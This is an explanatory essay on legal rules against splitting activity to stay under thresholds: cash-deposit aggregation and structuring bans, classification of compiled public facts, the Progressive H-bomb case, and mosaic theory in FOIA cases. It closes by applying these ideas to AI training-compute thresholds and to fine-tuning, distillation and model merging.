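# Rules against splitting activity to stay below a threshold, from state secrets and cash deposits to AI model releases

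## Thresholds, splitting, and three legal responses

A legal threshold is a quantity above which a duty applies. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In the European Union, developers normally take on extra duties once the training of an AI model has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Below the threshold the duty usually disappears, so a person who divides one large activity into several small ones may escape the rule while doing just as much of what the legislators were worried about. Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below a threshold, whatever the motive, which is often innocent. A shopkeeper who has never heard of the reporting rule may split a month's income into about thirty deposits because she banks her takings every evening.

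American lawmakers have dealt with splitting for decades in cash reporting and the protection of state secrets. The problem now arises for AI too, because a developer could release a capable model in separate parts, each below the legal threshold.

### Why laws have thresholds, and what people do about them

Thresholds are easy to apply because an official only has to check a number against the statute, rather than investigate whether a firm is "important" or a payment "suspicious", and perhaps get it wrong. They also spare small actors, who are burdened most by the fixed costs of compliance. Nearly every country with a value-added tax lets firms below some level of turnover stay out of the system. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes several similar thresholds in American securities law. From 1992, companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than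 $25 million could disclose less about their finances, their executives' pay and their owners, and in 2008 regulators extended this relief to companies below $75 million. Companies below about $75 million are also exempt from hiring an outside auditor to attest to their internal controls.

Officials weigh costs when they set a threshold, and they revisit it. The cash threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that his department was working on increases to relieve small banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

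The whole duty applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A company worth $74 million and a company worth $76 million look much the same to an investor, yet only the second has to pay for the audit. Economists look for the effect of a threshold by comparing the number of firms or deals just below it with the number they would expect without it. They call an excess "bunching". Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant bunching of listed American companies around several regulatory thresholds, and inferred from it that disclosure and governance rules cost the median firm 4.1% of its market value.

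Mergers follow the same pattern. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities before they complete a merger above a certain value. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a *Journal of Finance* article on deals between 2001 and 2019, reports 28% to 45% more deals than expected immediately below that threshold. The excess is absent at values further from the threshold and in hotels and real estate, where mergers never need notification. These two checks make it hard to attribute the excess to a preference for round numbers or a general habit of deal-making.

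Strictly, this is evidence of people staying under thresholds, not of splitting. But it establishes that the motive is real and widespread. Where splitting is possible, it ought to be more tempting than staying small, because a person who splits gives up very little, while a company that stops at $74 million gives up growth.

### Adding up, asking why, and looking at the whole

Suppose a customer deposits $4,000 in cash at her bank in the morning, another $4,000 at noon and a third $4,000 before closing. No single deposit exceeds $10,000, but the federal regulation, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR), requires the bank to treat the three as one transaction if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. These deposits total $12,000, so the bank files a report. This is an aggregation rule, which applies the threshold to the sum of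 separate acts, regardless of the customer's reasons for making three deposits.

If she instead makes the deposits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, no day's total passes $10,000 and the aggregation rule doesn't require a report. The next section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids anyone to structure cash transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. This is a purpose test, since it penalises splitting only when the person split in order to avoid the duty. Two customers can therefore make identical deposits on the same days with only one of them breaking the law. A purpose test can catch splitting that no fixed period would, but somebody has to prove what the customer intended.

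The third response comes from the law of state secrets, and an invented example shows why it was needed. An army has twelve bases in a foreign country and wants to keep secret which one houses a particular battalion. A press release mentions that the battalion is in the country. A public tender for its catering shows that it is on the coast, where the army has four bases. A soldier's home-town newspaper prints a photograph of her with the battalion's base helicopters, and three of the twelve bases have helicopters. Each item alone is consistent with several bases, but if only one coastal base has helicopters, the three items together identify it.

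*Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) lets American officials classify such a combination if the compiled items reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. This is a compilation test, which depends on whether the combination reveals or does something that none of its parts does alone.

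The deposits and the facts call for different tests because facts, unlike deposits, generally can't be added up. Every dollar counts the same, so a bank needs to know only the total. Facts about the battalion have no common unit. A hundred more items about its sports results would bring a reader no closer to learning about the base, but one about helicopters would be enough. An aggregation rule for facts would therefore have nothing to count, except perhaps pages. A compilation test would not catch split deposits, because three bundles totaling $12,000 reveal nothing together that they don't reveal separately.

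The Department of Defense (DoD) manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells officials who make classification decisions to avoid classifying a compilation merely because it puts a significant amount of information in one place, unless they can explain the damage that disclosure would do. The compilation must reveal something that the separate pieces of information do not.

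*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, uses arithmetic to argue that releasing unclassified items does no damage, however many an adversary collects. It assigns a damage of 1 to the release of one item at the lowest level of secrecy and 0 to the release of an unclassified item, so any number of unclassified items adds up to zero. The sum is correct, but it assumes that damage accumulates item by item, as cash does, which is not true in the battalion example. Quist has better arguments, above all that an adversary can usually assemble public facts without help.

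He also repeats a puzzle that is hard to resolve with the compilation test. The location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is secret. The puzzle is whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 is secret. The silos are all alike, so they resemble deposits more than the clues to the battalion, and no particular silo makes the list secret. An official could choose a number, but that would be another threshold, and a person could publish two lists that each stayed below it.

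### What every such rule must settle

Lawmakers have to answer the same six questions whichever response they choose, and much of the disagreement over rules against splitting is about one of those questions.

- What is added? A bank adds up cash, and it totals the money coming in separately from the money going out. A business that takes cash in instalments has to add differently. Under another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it looks at payments on a single transaction or on related transactions, so the purchase ties them together and not the date.

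- Whose acts are added? FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the cash rules, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 in his employer's. A bank that is aware of both has to treat him as having deposited $11,000. Because the rule also covers transactions on a person's behalf, two couriers working for one owner count together.

- Over what period? This is the aggregation window. For banks it is one business day, with money deposited at night or over a weekend counted on the next one. CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313* gives the version for casinos, which use a "gaming day". The executive order on secrets sets no window for compilations, and it is hard to see how it could, since a fact published this year may complete a picture that others began ten years ago.

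- What state of mind does the rule require, and whose? The bank's duty to add depends on what the bank knows. The customer's purpose is irrelevant to that duty and decisive under the ban on structuring. An official who classifies a compilation need not find that anybody meant any harm.

- Who can see the total? A bank must add transactions across all of its domestic branches, as FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for American bank examiners, explains. That duty stops at the edge of the bank, so deposits at unrelated banks leave each of them with a partial figure. For a casino, knowledge includes what its employees learn from examining its own books and logs. With public facts the difficulty is greater still, because the person best placed to see the total may be the adversary.

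- What is the remedy? Aggregation leads only to a report, and the customer keeps her money. A ban on structuring leads to punishment. Classification leads to secrecy, which works only if officials act before the pieces are out. A bank can file a late report; nobody can unpublish a fact that an adversary has already copied.

### Training compute, and what people do with a released model

The AI models that these laws cover consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares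 the total to the distance a car has travelled. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

Legislators care about a model's capability, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, but nobody can measure capability as directly as an amount of cash. Compute serves as a rough proxy because models trained with more compute, on more data and with more parameters, tend to perform better, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Because training a frontier model costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also leaves universities, small companies and individual researchers unaffected.

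They acknowledge that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can deliver the same performance with fewer operations, so they want regulators to treat the threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, not as a measurement of danger. Others doubt the whole approach. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill based partly on a threshold of 10^26 operations, writing that the debate was about whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. The worry about bunching also applies to models. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), objects that a compute threshold gives companies a reason to keep models below it without making them any safer.

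The count is simplest when one developer trains one model from scratch and keeps it. Often that is not what happens.

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, run it, modify it and combine it with others. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

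Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, specially chosen dataset, to suit it to a task or make it follow instructions. It uses the same operations as the original training, but took less than a tenth as much compute in the three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot. Most researchers think that it sharpens abilities a model already has and adds little general capability, although the gains on a narrow task such as mathematics can be large. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning makes a statistically significant difference, of about 2%, when it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that the United States count it towards the federal threshold then in force once it exceeds 15%. (President Trump revoked the order containing that threshold in January 2025.) These figures are less exact than they look, because they come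 from experiments not designed to measure this.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than it would otherwise need. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this or similar ways. Whether to count the operations used to train the teacher toward the student's total depends on whose acts should be added together, which is an awkward question when the teacher belongs to a different company.

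Merging combines the parameters of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging corresponding parameters. It generally requires models with the same internal layout, and it needs little or no further training, so it adds almost nothing to the compute count. A regulator can add up training operations as she would dollars, so two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train total 1.2 × 10^25. But she would have to test the merged model to find out whether it can do anything that neither original model could.

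## Secrets compiled from public facts, and the Progressive case

### Applying the two conditions to a list of titles

Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a compilation of unclassified items can be classified if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. The order was still in force in July 2026, when its implementing regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), continued to cite it as their authority.

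The first condition is harder to meet because the ordinary standards have four parts. An official with the authority to create secrets must make the decision. The government must own the information, control it, or have produced it itself or through contractors. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans and intelligence sources. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. If she has significant doubt, she must leave the information unclassified.

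Suppose a naval laboratory publishes the titles of its research projects every year, and every title is unclassified. One year, three of its sixty projects concern the detection of quiet submarines. Four years later, twenty-two of sixty do. A reader can learn from one of these titles only that the laboratory studies submarines, but can learn by comparing the two lists that the subject has grown from a twentieth of its projects to more than a third.

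No individual title shows that growth, so the example meets the condition that the items must not already reveal the association. It would not meet the condition if one title were "Expansion of the submarine detection program, year four", because that title would reveal the growth by itself, and the official would have to consider classifying the title.

She then applies the ordinary standards. The laboratory produced the lists, and the trend concerns military capabilities. She can also describe the damage. A rival navy would learn where American research was heading and could start modifying its submarines years earlier. If the lists had shown a shift towards payroll software, the trend would have been just as new to the reader, but she could not have described any damage. She also could not classify lists showing that the laboratory had paid for the same failed project under five names,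 because the order forbids classifying information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment.

Shorter lists raise the same difficulty as the missile silos. The trend is still obvious if the laboratory drops one or two of the twenty-two submarine titles, and nobody can say in advance how many it would have to drop to hide the trend. The battalion's location was easier to protect, because withholding the photograph of the helicopters would have been enough.

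The Department of Defense had a real list of this kind in the indexes to its Technical Abstract Bulletins, which gave the titles of reports on defense research. It issued the indexes unclassified for several years, then began to classify them because it believed that the titles together revealed research trends. Arvin Quist describes the result in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. A requester sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, and in 1976 a federal court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. Every title was unclassified on its own, so the department released the whole index. The court never decided whether the titles could properly be classified together. In 1987, in another suit over the bulletins, an appeals court accepted that the department could classify a compilation, but sent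 the case back, partly so that the trial court could find out whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who notices a revealing pattern may classify it herself only by applying a decision that an authorized official has already made, for instance in a guide saying that the laboratory's research trends are secret. Officials call this derivative classification. If the compilation reveals something the guide does not cover, she must refer it to an official who can make an original decision. In 2017, the last year with government-wide totals, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The figures are rough, and the government later stopped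 reporting them because the agencies' data were so poor. But they suggest that the wording of the guides determines the outcome in far more cases than an official's new review of a compilation does.

In July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling the Navy's classifiers to consider compilation when they updated their classification guides, because of "the large volume of data" on the Navy's networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, reported that the instructions covered guides on subjects from undersea warfare to deception.

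Volume alone is not enough, but it makes a new association more likely. A thousand maintenance records contain 499,500 possible pairs, and ten thousand contain nearly fifty million, not counting combinations of three or more. Search software also makes the revealing combinations much easier to find than they were in filing cabinets. The Navy therefore had a good reason to look for them, but no one classifying the records could examine fifty million pairs.

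The Federation of American Scientists warned that the policy "lends itself to misuse" because it depends on even more subjective judgments than ordinary classification does. An official who classifies a compilation has to justify the decision by what someone could infer from it, rather than by a single secret item such as a blueprint. Bad decisions are hard to challenge as a result, especially since she may leave her reason off the document if stating it would reveal more classified information.

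### Quist's objection

Quist was a classification officer at a Department of Energy site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, when he wrote the first version of his study for the department in 1991. He argues that if an adversary can make the same compilation from unprotected items, classifying the government's copy costs money and inconveniences honest users without stopping the adversary. It also makes the whole classification system less credible, because people take a secrecy stamp less seriously once they have seen it on something anybody could put together.

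His argument rests on what officials at the Department of Energy call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified. *Classification of Compilations of Information* compares this to cutting a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle. At least one important piece must remain secret, or someone could reassemble the photograph. So if a set of unclassified pieces reveals a secret, someone has probably made the mistake of leaving one of them unclassified. The remedy is to correct the guide and classify that piece.

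On this view, most supposed compilation cases are of two kinds. In the first, the government is trying to protect a list it has no means of protecting. In the second, officials should have classified the revealing fact at its source. Quist would put the research titles in the second group, because if the trend in the laboratory's work is a real secret, the titles that expose it should be secret too.

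A committee under Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, had already objected in 1956, when it reviewed secrecy at the Department of Defense. The committee gave the department's classification of compiled public data as an example of an "attempt to do the impossible", according to *Classification of Compilations of Information*.

The keystone principle works less well for a trend, which may have no keystone. Quist quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin that describes a similar problem with production and shipping records. Each record showed a trivial quantity, but enough of them would reveal a significant total. The commission responded by classifying enough individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of unclassified ones.

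The same method would solve the puzzle about the 500 missile silos. If officials decided that a list of 100 locations would do no harm but a longer one would, they could classify 400 locations and leave the other 100 unclassified. People could then never collect more than 100 unclassified locations, however they combined or divided their lists. This applies an aggregation rule in advance, so officials don't have to watch what people publish later, but somebody still has to choose the number before the locations become public.

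Quist's remedy places a heavy burden on the people who write the guides. He says they should assume every reader is an expert who knows all the related unclassified information. They would then have to foresee the combinations such a reader could make. Even if they did, another agency might publish the missing piece a year later. His remedy can also create more secrets than it removes. To hide the laboratory's trend by classifying titles, officials might have to withhold nineteen of the twenty-two, and researchers elsewhere in government would lose a convenient way to find out who was working on what. Classifying only the list would leave each title available to someone who needed it.

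Whether that compromise protects anything depends on whether the unclassified items are already public. Some are on a public website, but others, like many maintenance records on a naval network, have never left the government. Quist's point about the adversary is very strong for published items but weaker for internal records, since a foreign government would still have to obtain those one at a time, and somebody might notice.

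In the early 1980s, a newspaper reporter asked the Army for readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused because it considered the ratings together secret. The trial judge pointed out that different people could request the ratings of different units, one by one, and so avoid the compilation problem entirely. The Army replied that it would have detected such an attempt early and withheld the ratings. An appeals court sided with the Army, deferring to its reading of its own regulation. Soon after its first refusal, the Army had also classified the ratings of single units, which is the correction Quist recommends.

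Quist does allow one exception, for compilations to which the compiler has added something of substance. Alphabetizing an address list does not qualify, but a chemist who decides which published measurements are reliable enough for a handbook does add substance, and her judgments may be secret even though the measurements are not. Quist finds the same distinction in trade secret law, where a manufacturer cannot claim a collection of ordinary shop practices as a secret but can protect a unique combination of publicly known components that gives it a competitive advantage.

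It is not always clear whether a compiler has only arranged information or also added some. In 1978 a federal court considered a chronological list of National Security Council memorandum titles. The government said that the unclassified titles, seen together, would show foreign analysts which problems worried the United States and how it reacted to world events. The judge upheld the classification of the whole list but left the requester free to ask for any existing document that gave the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist treats the dates and sequence as information that the compiler added, but they could equally be the "additional association or relationship" of section 1.7(e). His rule and the executive order therefore conflict less than they seem to. The real conflict is over lists like the silo locations, where neither the order of the items nor an expert's judgment adds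 anything.

### People who never held the secret

All of these cases concern documents that the government holds. A historian who copied the laboratory's titles from library shelves would have made her own compilation, which the government would neither own nor control. Section 1.7(e) would give officials no power over her, because an executive order directs the executive branch and binds other people mainly through the contracts and nondisclosure agreements they sign to get access to secrets.

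The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear weapons are the main exception to this dependence on executive orders. They fall under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whose category of "Restricted Data" covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data that the government has formally declassified. There is no exception for data that a private person worked out alone, so lawyers call such information "born secret". It is illegal to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a court to stop the disclosure in advance.

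In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland was an anti-nuclear campaigner who had trained as an Air Force pilot. His article explained how a hydrogen bomb works, and he and the magazine maintained that everything in it was already public.

Officials met the editors and offered to rewrite the article without the parts they considered restricted, but the magazine refused. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily have uncovered what the officials were calling perhaps the country's most important secret, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. On March 9, 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He held one public hearing and one closed hearing. The editors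 and Morland missed the closed hearing because they refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign agreements restricting what they could later write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

Warren summarized both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same data and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government's broadest reply was that it could censor even information from the public domain if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", that information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This applied the theory of compilation to a private citizen, without requiring any single fact to be secret. The government also argued more narrowly that the article contained a core of information that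 nobody had ever published, and if that was true, it hardly needed the broader argument.

The physicist Hans Bethe, who had himself written publicly about the hydrogen bomb, supported the narrower argument. He swore that sizeable portions of the article described the weapon's essential design, and that the public literature did not reveal that design. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had objected to one of Bethe's own articles in *Scientific American*, and the magazine had reluctantly changed it and burned 3,000 printed copies.

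On March 28, Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until a full trial. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he had first pleaded with the magazine to censor itself. He said no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

Warren's main finding was that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm. He added that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed skill to recognize what was relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. As an example of such skill, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

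The Taylor example supports Quist's position at least as well as Warren's. Warren used it to show that a fact may be hidden from most readers even when the evidence for it is public. Quist would have officials assume that every reader is as skilled as Taylor and therefore withhold the photograph. That assumption is safer when the concern is a foreign weapons program, which can hire physicists. Knoll's remark also supports Quist's position, because if a journalist with little scientific training could work out the design, a national laboratory surely could.

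Warren answered that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, some twenty-six years after the United States exploded its first, so the information could not be as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed. But the other countries might have lacked factories, materials or any wish for such a weapon, which weakens his argument. Warren also wrote that building one took a large and sophisticated industry, and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. He feared that it would save a medium-sized country time by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he described a French team in the late 1930s whose work on nuclear chain reactions contained an oversight that seems elementary now, but that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

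Quist accepts delay, a more modest aim than secrecy, for scientific data that take expertise to produce, but rejects it for compilations that require only patience. He mentions a guideline from the wartime bomb project of fifteen person-years of effort, which officials used when considering whether to declassify something. By Warren's account, Morland's article took expertise to produce.

Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but later courts could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it to publish might help to bring about a nuclear war. He did not estimate how likely that was, and without an estimate the argument would justify suppressing almost anything connected with a sufficiently terrible weapon. But he did distinguish the case from the Pentagon Papers, the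 secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print in 1971. Those papers described events at least three years old, the government had given no convincing account of the harm, and no specific statute covered them.

The decision gives only limited support to the idea that public facts can add up to a secret, though many later readers have treated it as establishing this. The support is limited because Warren found that some of the crucial concepts were not public at all, and he made that finding at a preliminary stage, from written statements. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them, and no higher court reviewed its reasoning.

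### After publication

The injunction bound only the magazine, Knoll, Morland and the managing editor, Samuel Day, so anyone else could still do the same research. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the design of the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then abandoned its case as moot, because the disclosure that the injunction was meant to prevent had already happened. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

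The government could have kept fighting Morland's article by arguing that it was clearer or more complete than the letter. But its own argument made this difficult. If a skilled person could combine scattered facts into a secret, then each new publication gave the next person more facts to combine and made the task require less skill. The government would have had to find and sue each new compiler before she published, and by suing it would have shown the world that her version was worth reading.

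Officials who want to reclassify documents they have released face a similar limit. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency head must decide, document by document, that reclassifying properly released information is necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage. The government must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials should consider how long the public has had access to paper documents and whether researchers have used or copied them. For material on the internet, they should consider how often people opened it and whether anyone copied or publicized it. The naval laboratory could perhaps recover a list that it sent to six universities last week, but not one that had been on its website for a year.

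Unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so an official with a clearance may have to go on protecting a fact that her neighbor has read in the newspaper. The regulations also treat people with and without clearances differently when the government recalls a document it once released. Officials brief recipients who hold clearances on their continuing legal obligations. They brief other recipients "to the extent practicable", tell them not to disclose the information, and ask them to sign an acknowledgement.

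## The mosaic argument in court

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency can refuse a request for a record only if the record falls under one of nine exemptions. If the record looks harmless, the agency may still withhold it by relying on mosaic theory, the claim that individually harmless pieces of information can become harmful when combined.

Exemption 1 covers classified records, including compilations classified under section 1.7(e). Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 7(A) covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". An agency that uses Exemption 3 or 7(A) doesn't have to classify anything, so it can make a mosaic argument without meeting the conditions in section 1.7(e).

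If the requester sues, the agency usually defends its refusal with affidavits, which are sworn written statements by officials. By law, the agency bears the burden of proof and judges must decide the question afresh, but they give considerable weight to officials' predictions about national security. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act explains that an agency need only show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause harm, and that courts accept some speculation in such predictions. The guide cites a 2017 ruling that let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, because the government had reasonably explained how they could reveal something "not evident from looking at the documents in isolation".

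### From intercepted telegrams to a list of detainees

Judges in FOIA cases borrowed much of their reasoning from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a surveillance lawsuit decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of intercepting their international messages without warrants. To win, they had to know whether the NSA had acquired any of those messages. The secretary of defense refused to confirm or deny it, citing the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit.

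The government was therefore withholding only a yes or a no for each plaintiff, but the answers together might reveal more than any one alone. Suppose a foreign organization had sent telegrams to three of the plaintiffs by one route and telephoned two others by another. From a single yes, the organization would learn that the NSA might have read its messages. If the NSA said yes for the first three plaintiffs and no for the other two, the organization could also work out which route the NSA was watching and switch to the other.

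The court asked only whether there was a "reasonable danger" that an answer would expose state secrets, and it owed the secretary's judgment the "utmost deference". The judges read secret affidavits, which the plaintiffs' lawyers were not allowed to see. The trial judge had also heard secret testimony from the NSA's deputy director. He had thought one of the two programs was too well known for an answer to do any harm. Congress had already investigated that program, which copied telegrams entering and leaving the country. The appeals court overruled him and upheld the privilege for both programs.

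Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, read the same secret affidavits and accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief". He pointed out that Congress had told judges in 1974 to review secrecy claims afresh in FOIA cases, so a merely curious member of the public would get a more searching review than a plaintiff who needed the information to enforce her constitutional rights.

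The inference in the U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) was much narrower. From 1953 to 1966, the CIA's MKULTRA program funded research on controlling human behavior. Some researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. At least 185 researchers and 80 institutions took part. When two people asked for their names, the CIA released the grant proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all the researchers.

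The Court allowed the CIA to withhold the researchers' names under Exemption 3, because a statute made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources". Withholding the institutions' names required a mosaic argument, that a reader could combine them with other information to identify the researchers. If a released proposal described an unusual drug experiment, a reader who learned which university had carried it out might find that only one psychologist there had ever worked on that drug.

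The Court accepted as proof the director's conclusion that a knowledgeable observer could often make this deduction. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the director knew "the whole picture" and judges did not, and that even explaining the refusal might help a foreign intelligence service. The CIA did not have to show that the names were still classified. It had declassified the information years earlier, according to the Department of Justice's account of the case.

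After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, 134 on federal criminal charges, and an undisclosed number as material witnesses (people thought to have relevant information). Civil liberties and press groups asked for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and when, where and why they were detained. The Justice Department withheld the names of the immigration detainees and the material witnesses, and the places where it had arrested and held people in all three groups.

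The trial judge ordered the department to release the names. She ruled that a mosaic argument could be used only under Exemption 1, and that Exemption 7(A) required each disclosure to be assessed individually. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, two to one, in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003) and let the department withhold everything. The majority reasoned that a complete list would give terrorist groups a "composite picture" of the investigation. A group would know where its own members were in September 2001, so it could tell from the list where investigators had been looking and which members they had missed.

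The second of those inferences works only if the list is complete. A name on a partial list still shows that the government found that person, but a missing name doesn't show that the government failed to find someone. The detainees are therefore an easier case than the 500 missile silos, because there is a reason to treat a complete list differently from one with most of the names. The majority stressed that the groups wanted every name, not "bits and pieces".

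The majority also accepted that terrorists might intimidate detainees who cooperated. This risk might have justified withholding the names by itself, without a mosaic argument, because releasing a single name is enough to endanger that person.

The evidence again consisted of affidavits, this time from two counterterrorism officials. The groups objected that terrorist organizations probably already knew which of their members were in custody. The majority replied, "We have no way of assessing that likelihood." It added that a list would confirm what an organization only suspected and would expose detainees who were not members but knew something useful.

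Judge David Tatel dissented, writing that the requesters had offered ample evidence of wrongdoing and that the public had an interest in how the government treated the detainees, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003). Earlier that month the department's inspector general had found "significant problems" with the detentions, according to *Anonymous Detentions Ruled Legal* in The Nation, which was one of the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2004.

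### Operation Mosaic

The FBI ran what its director, William Webster, called a test of the theory. In a 1982 article, he described "Operation Mosaic" and warned that a FOIA requester might uncover a source or an investigation by combining innocuous records with others released at a different time, or with what she already knew. A proper test could have supplied evidence that the affidavits lacked. But the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of a later court ruling, calls the operation a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s. The FBI also had an interest in a result that justified withholding more records.

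Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has sued the FBI repeatedly over its records, asked for the files on Operation Mosaic. The FBI told him that a search of one of its databases had found none. He had also asked for records of how the FBI had handled his requests, which included a "search slip", a spreadsheet listing 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to that search. Shapiro could see the discrepancy only by combining the slip with the FBI's answer, and the mosaic argument is about this kind of inference from separate disclosures.

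He lost in the trial court, but in December 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly in his favor in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. The judges ruled that the FBI had not explained itself well enough to win without a trial. It had first marked some files as responsive, then decided they were irrelevant without giving reasons. It had blacked out some file numbers without disclosing whether those files were irrelevant or destroyed. It also had not explained how it knew that other files had been destroyed.

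Another search had found three files containing the phrase "Operation Mosaic". The FBI dismissed them as "counterintelligence and organized crime information". Webster had written that the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest in those programs, so the judges wanted a fuller explanation for these files too. They sent the disputes back to the trial court, where the FBI could submit more evidence. At both sides' request, they also set aside the part of the earlier ruling about a further search, which the FBI had agreed to run.

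The D.C. Circuit did not order the FBI to release any file, and it did not rule on whether mosaic theory is sound. Its opinion contains nothing about how the FBI conducted the test or what the results were.

Shapiro might not get such a slip today. According to FOIA Advisor (2017), a judge in another of his suits ruled that the FBI could withhold search slips in certain sensitive cases if a savvy requester could use them to build a mosaic. An agency can therefore use the theory to withhold records of how it handled earlier requests, including requests about the theory.

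### Pozen's objection and the government's reply

In a 2005 article on the mosaic theory in FOIA cases, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that separate pieces of information "can take on added significance where combined with other items of information" (quoted in Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*). But he considered the way agencies applied the theory overbroad and impossible to disprove, and he argued that judges should scrutinize such claims more closely than precedent required. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) similarly calls the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but controversial as a justification for secrecy.

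The detainee cases illustrate why these claims are hard to disprove. The government's argument was that the list would tell terrorists any names they did not know and confirm the ones they did. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, let the government close immigration hearings for detainees partly because evidence missing from a hearing "could reveal what the investigation has not yet discovered". Since known, unknown and missing facts all became reasons for secrecy, it is hard to think of anything a requester could have shown to weaken the government's case.

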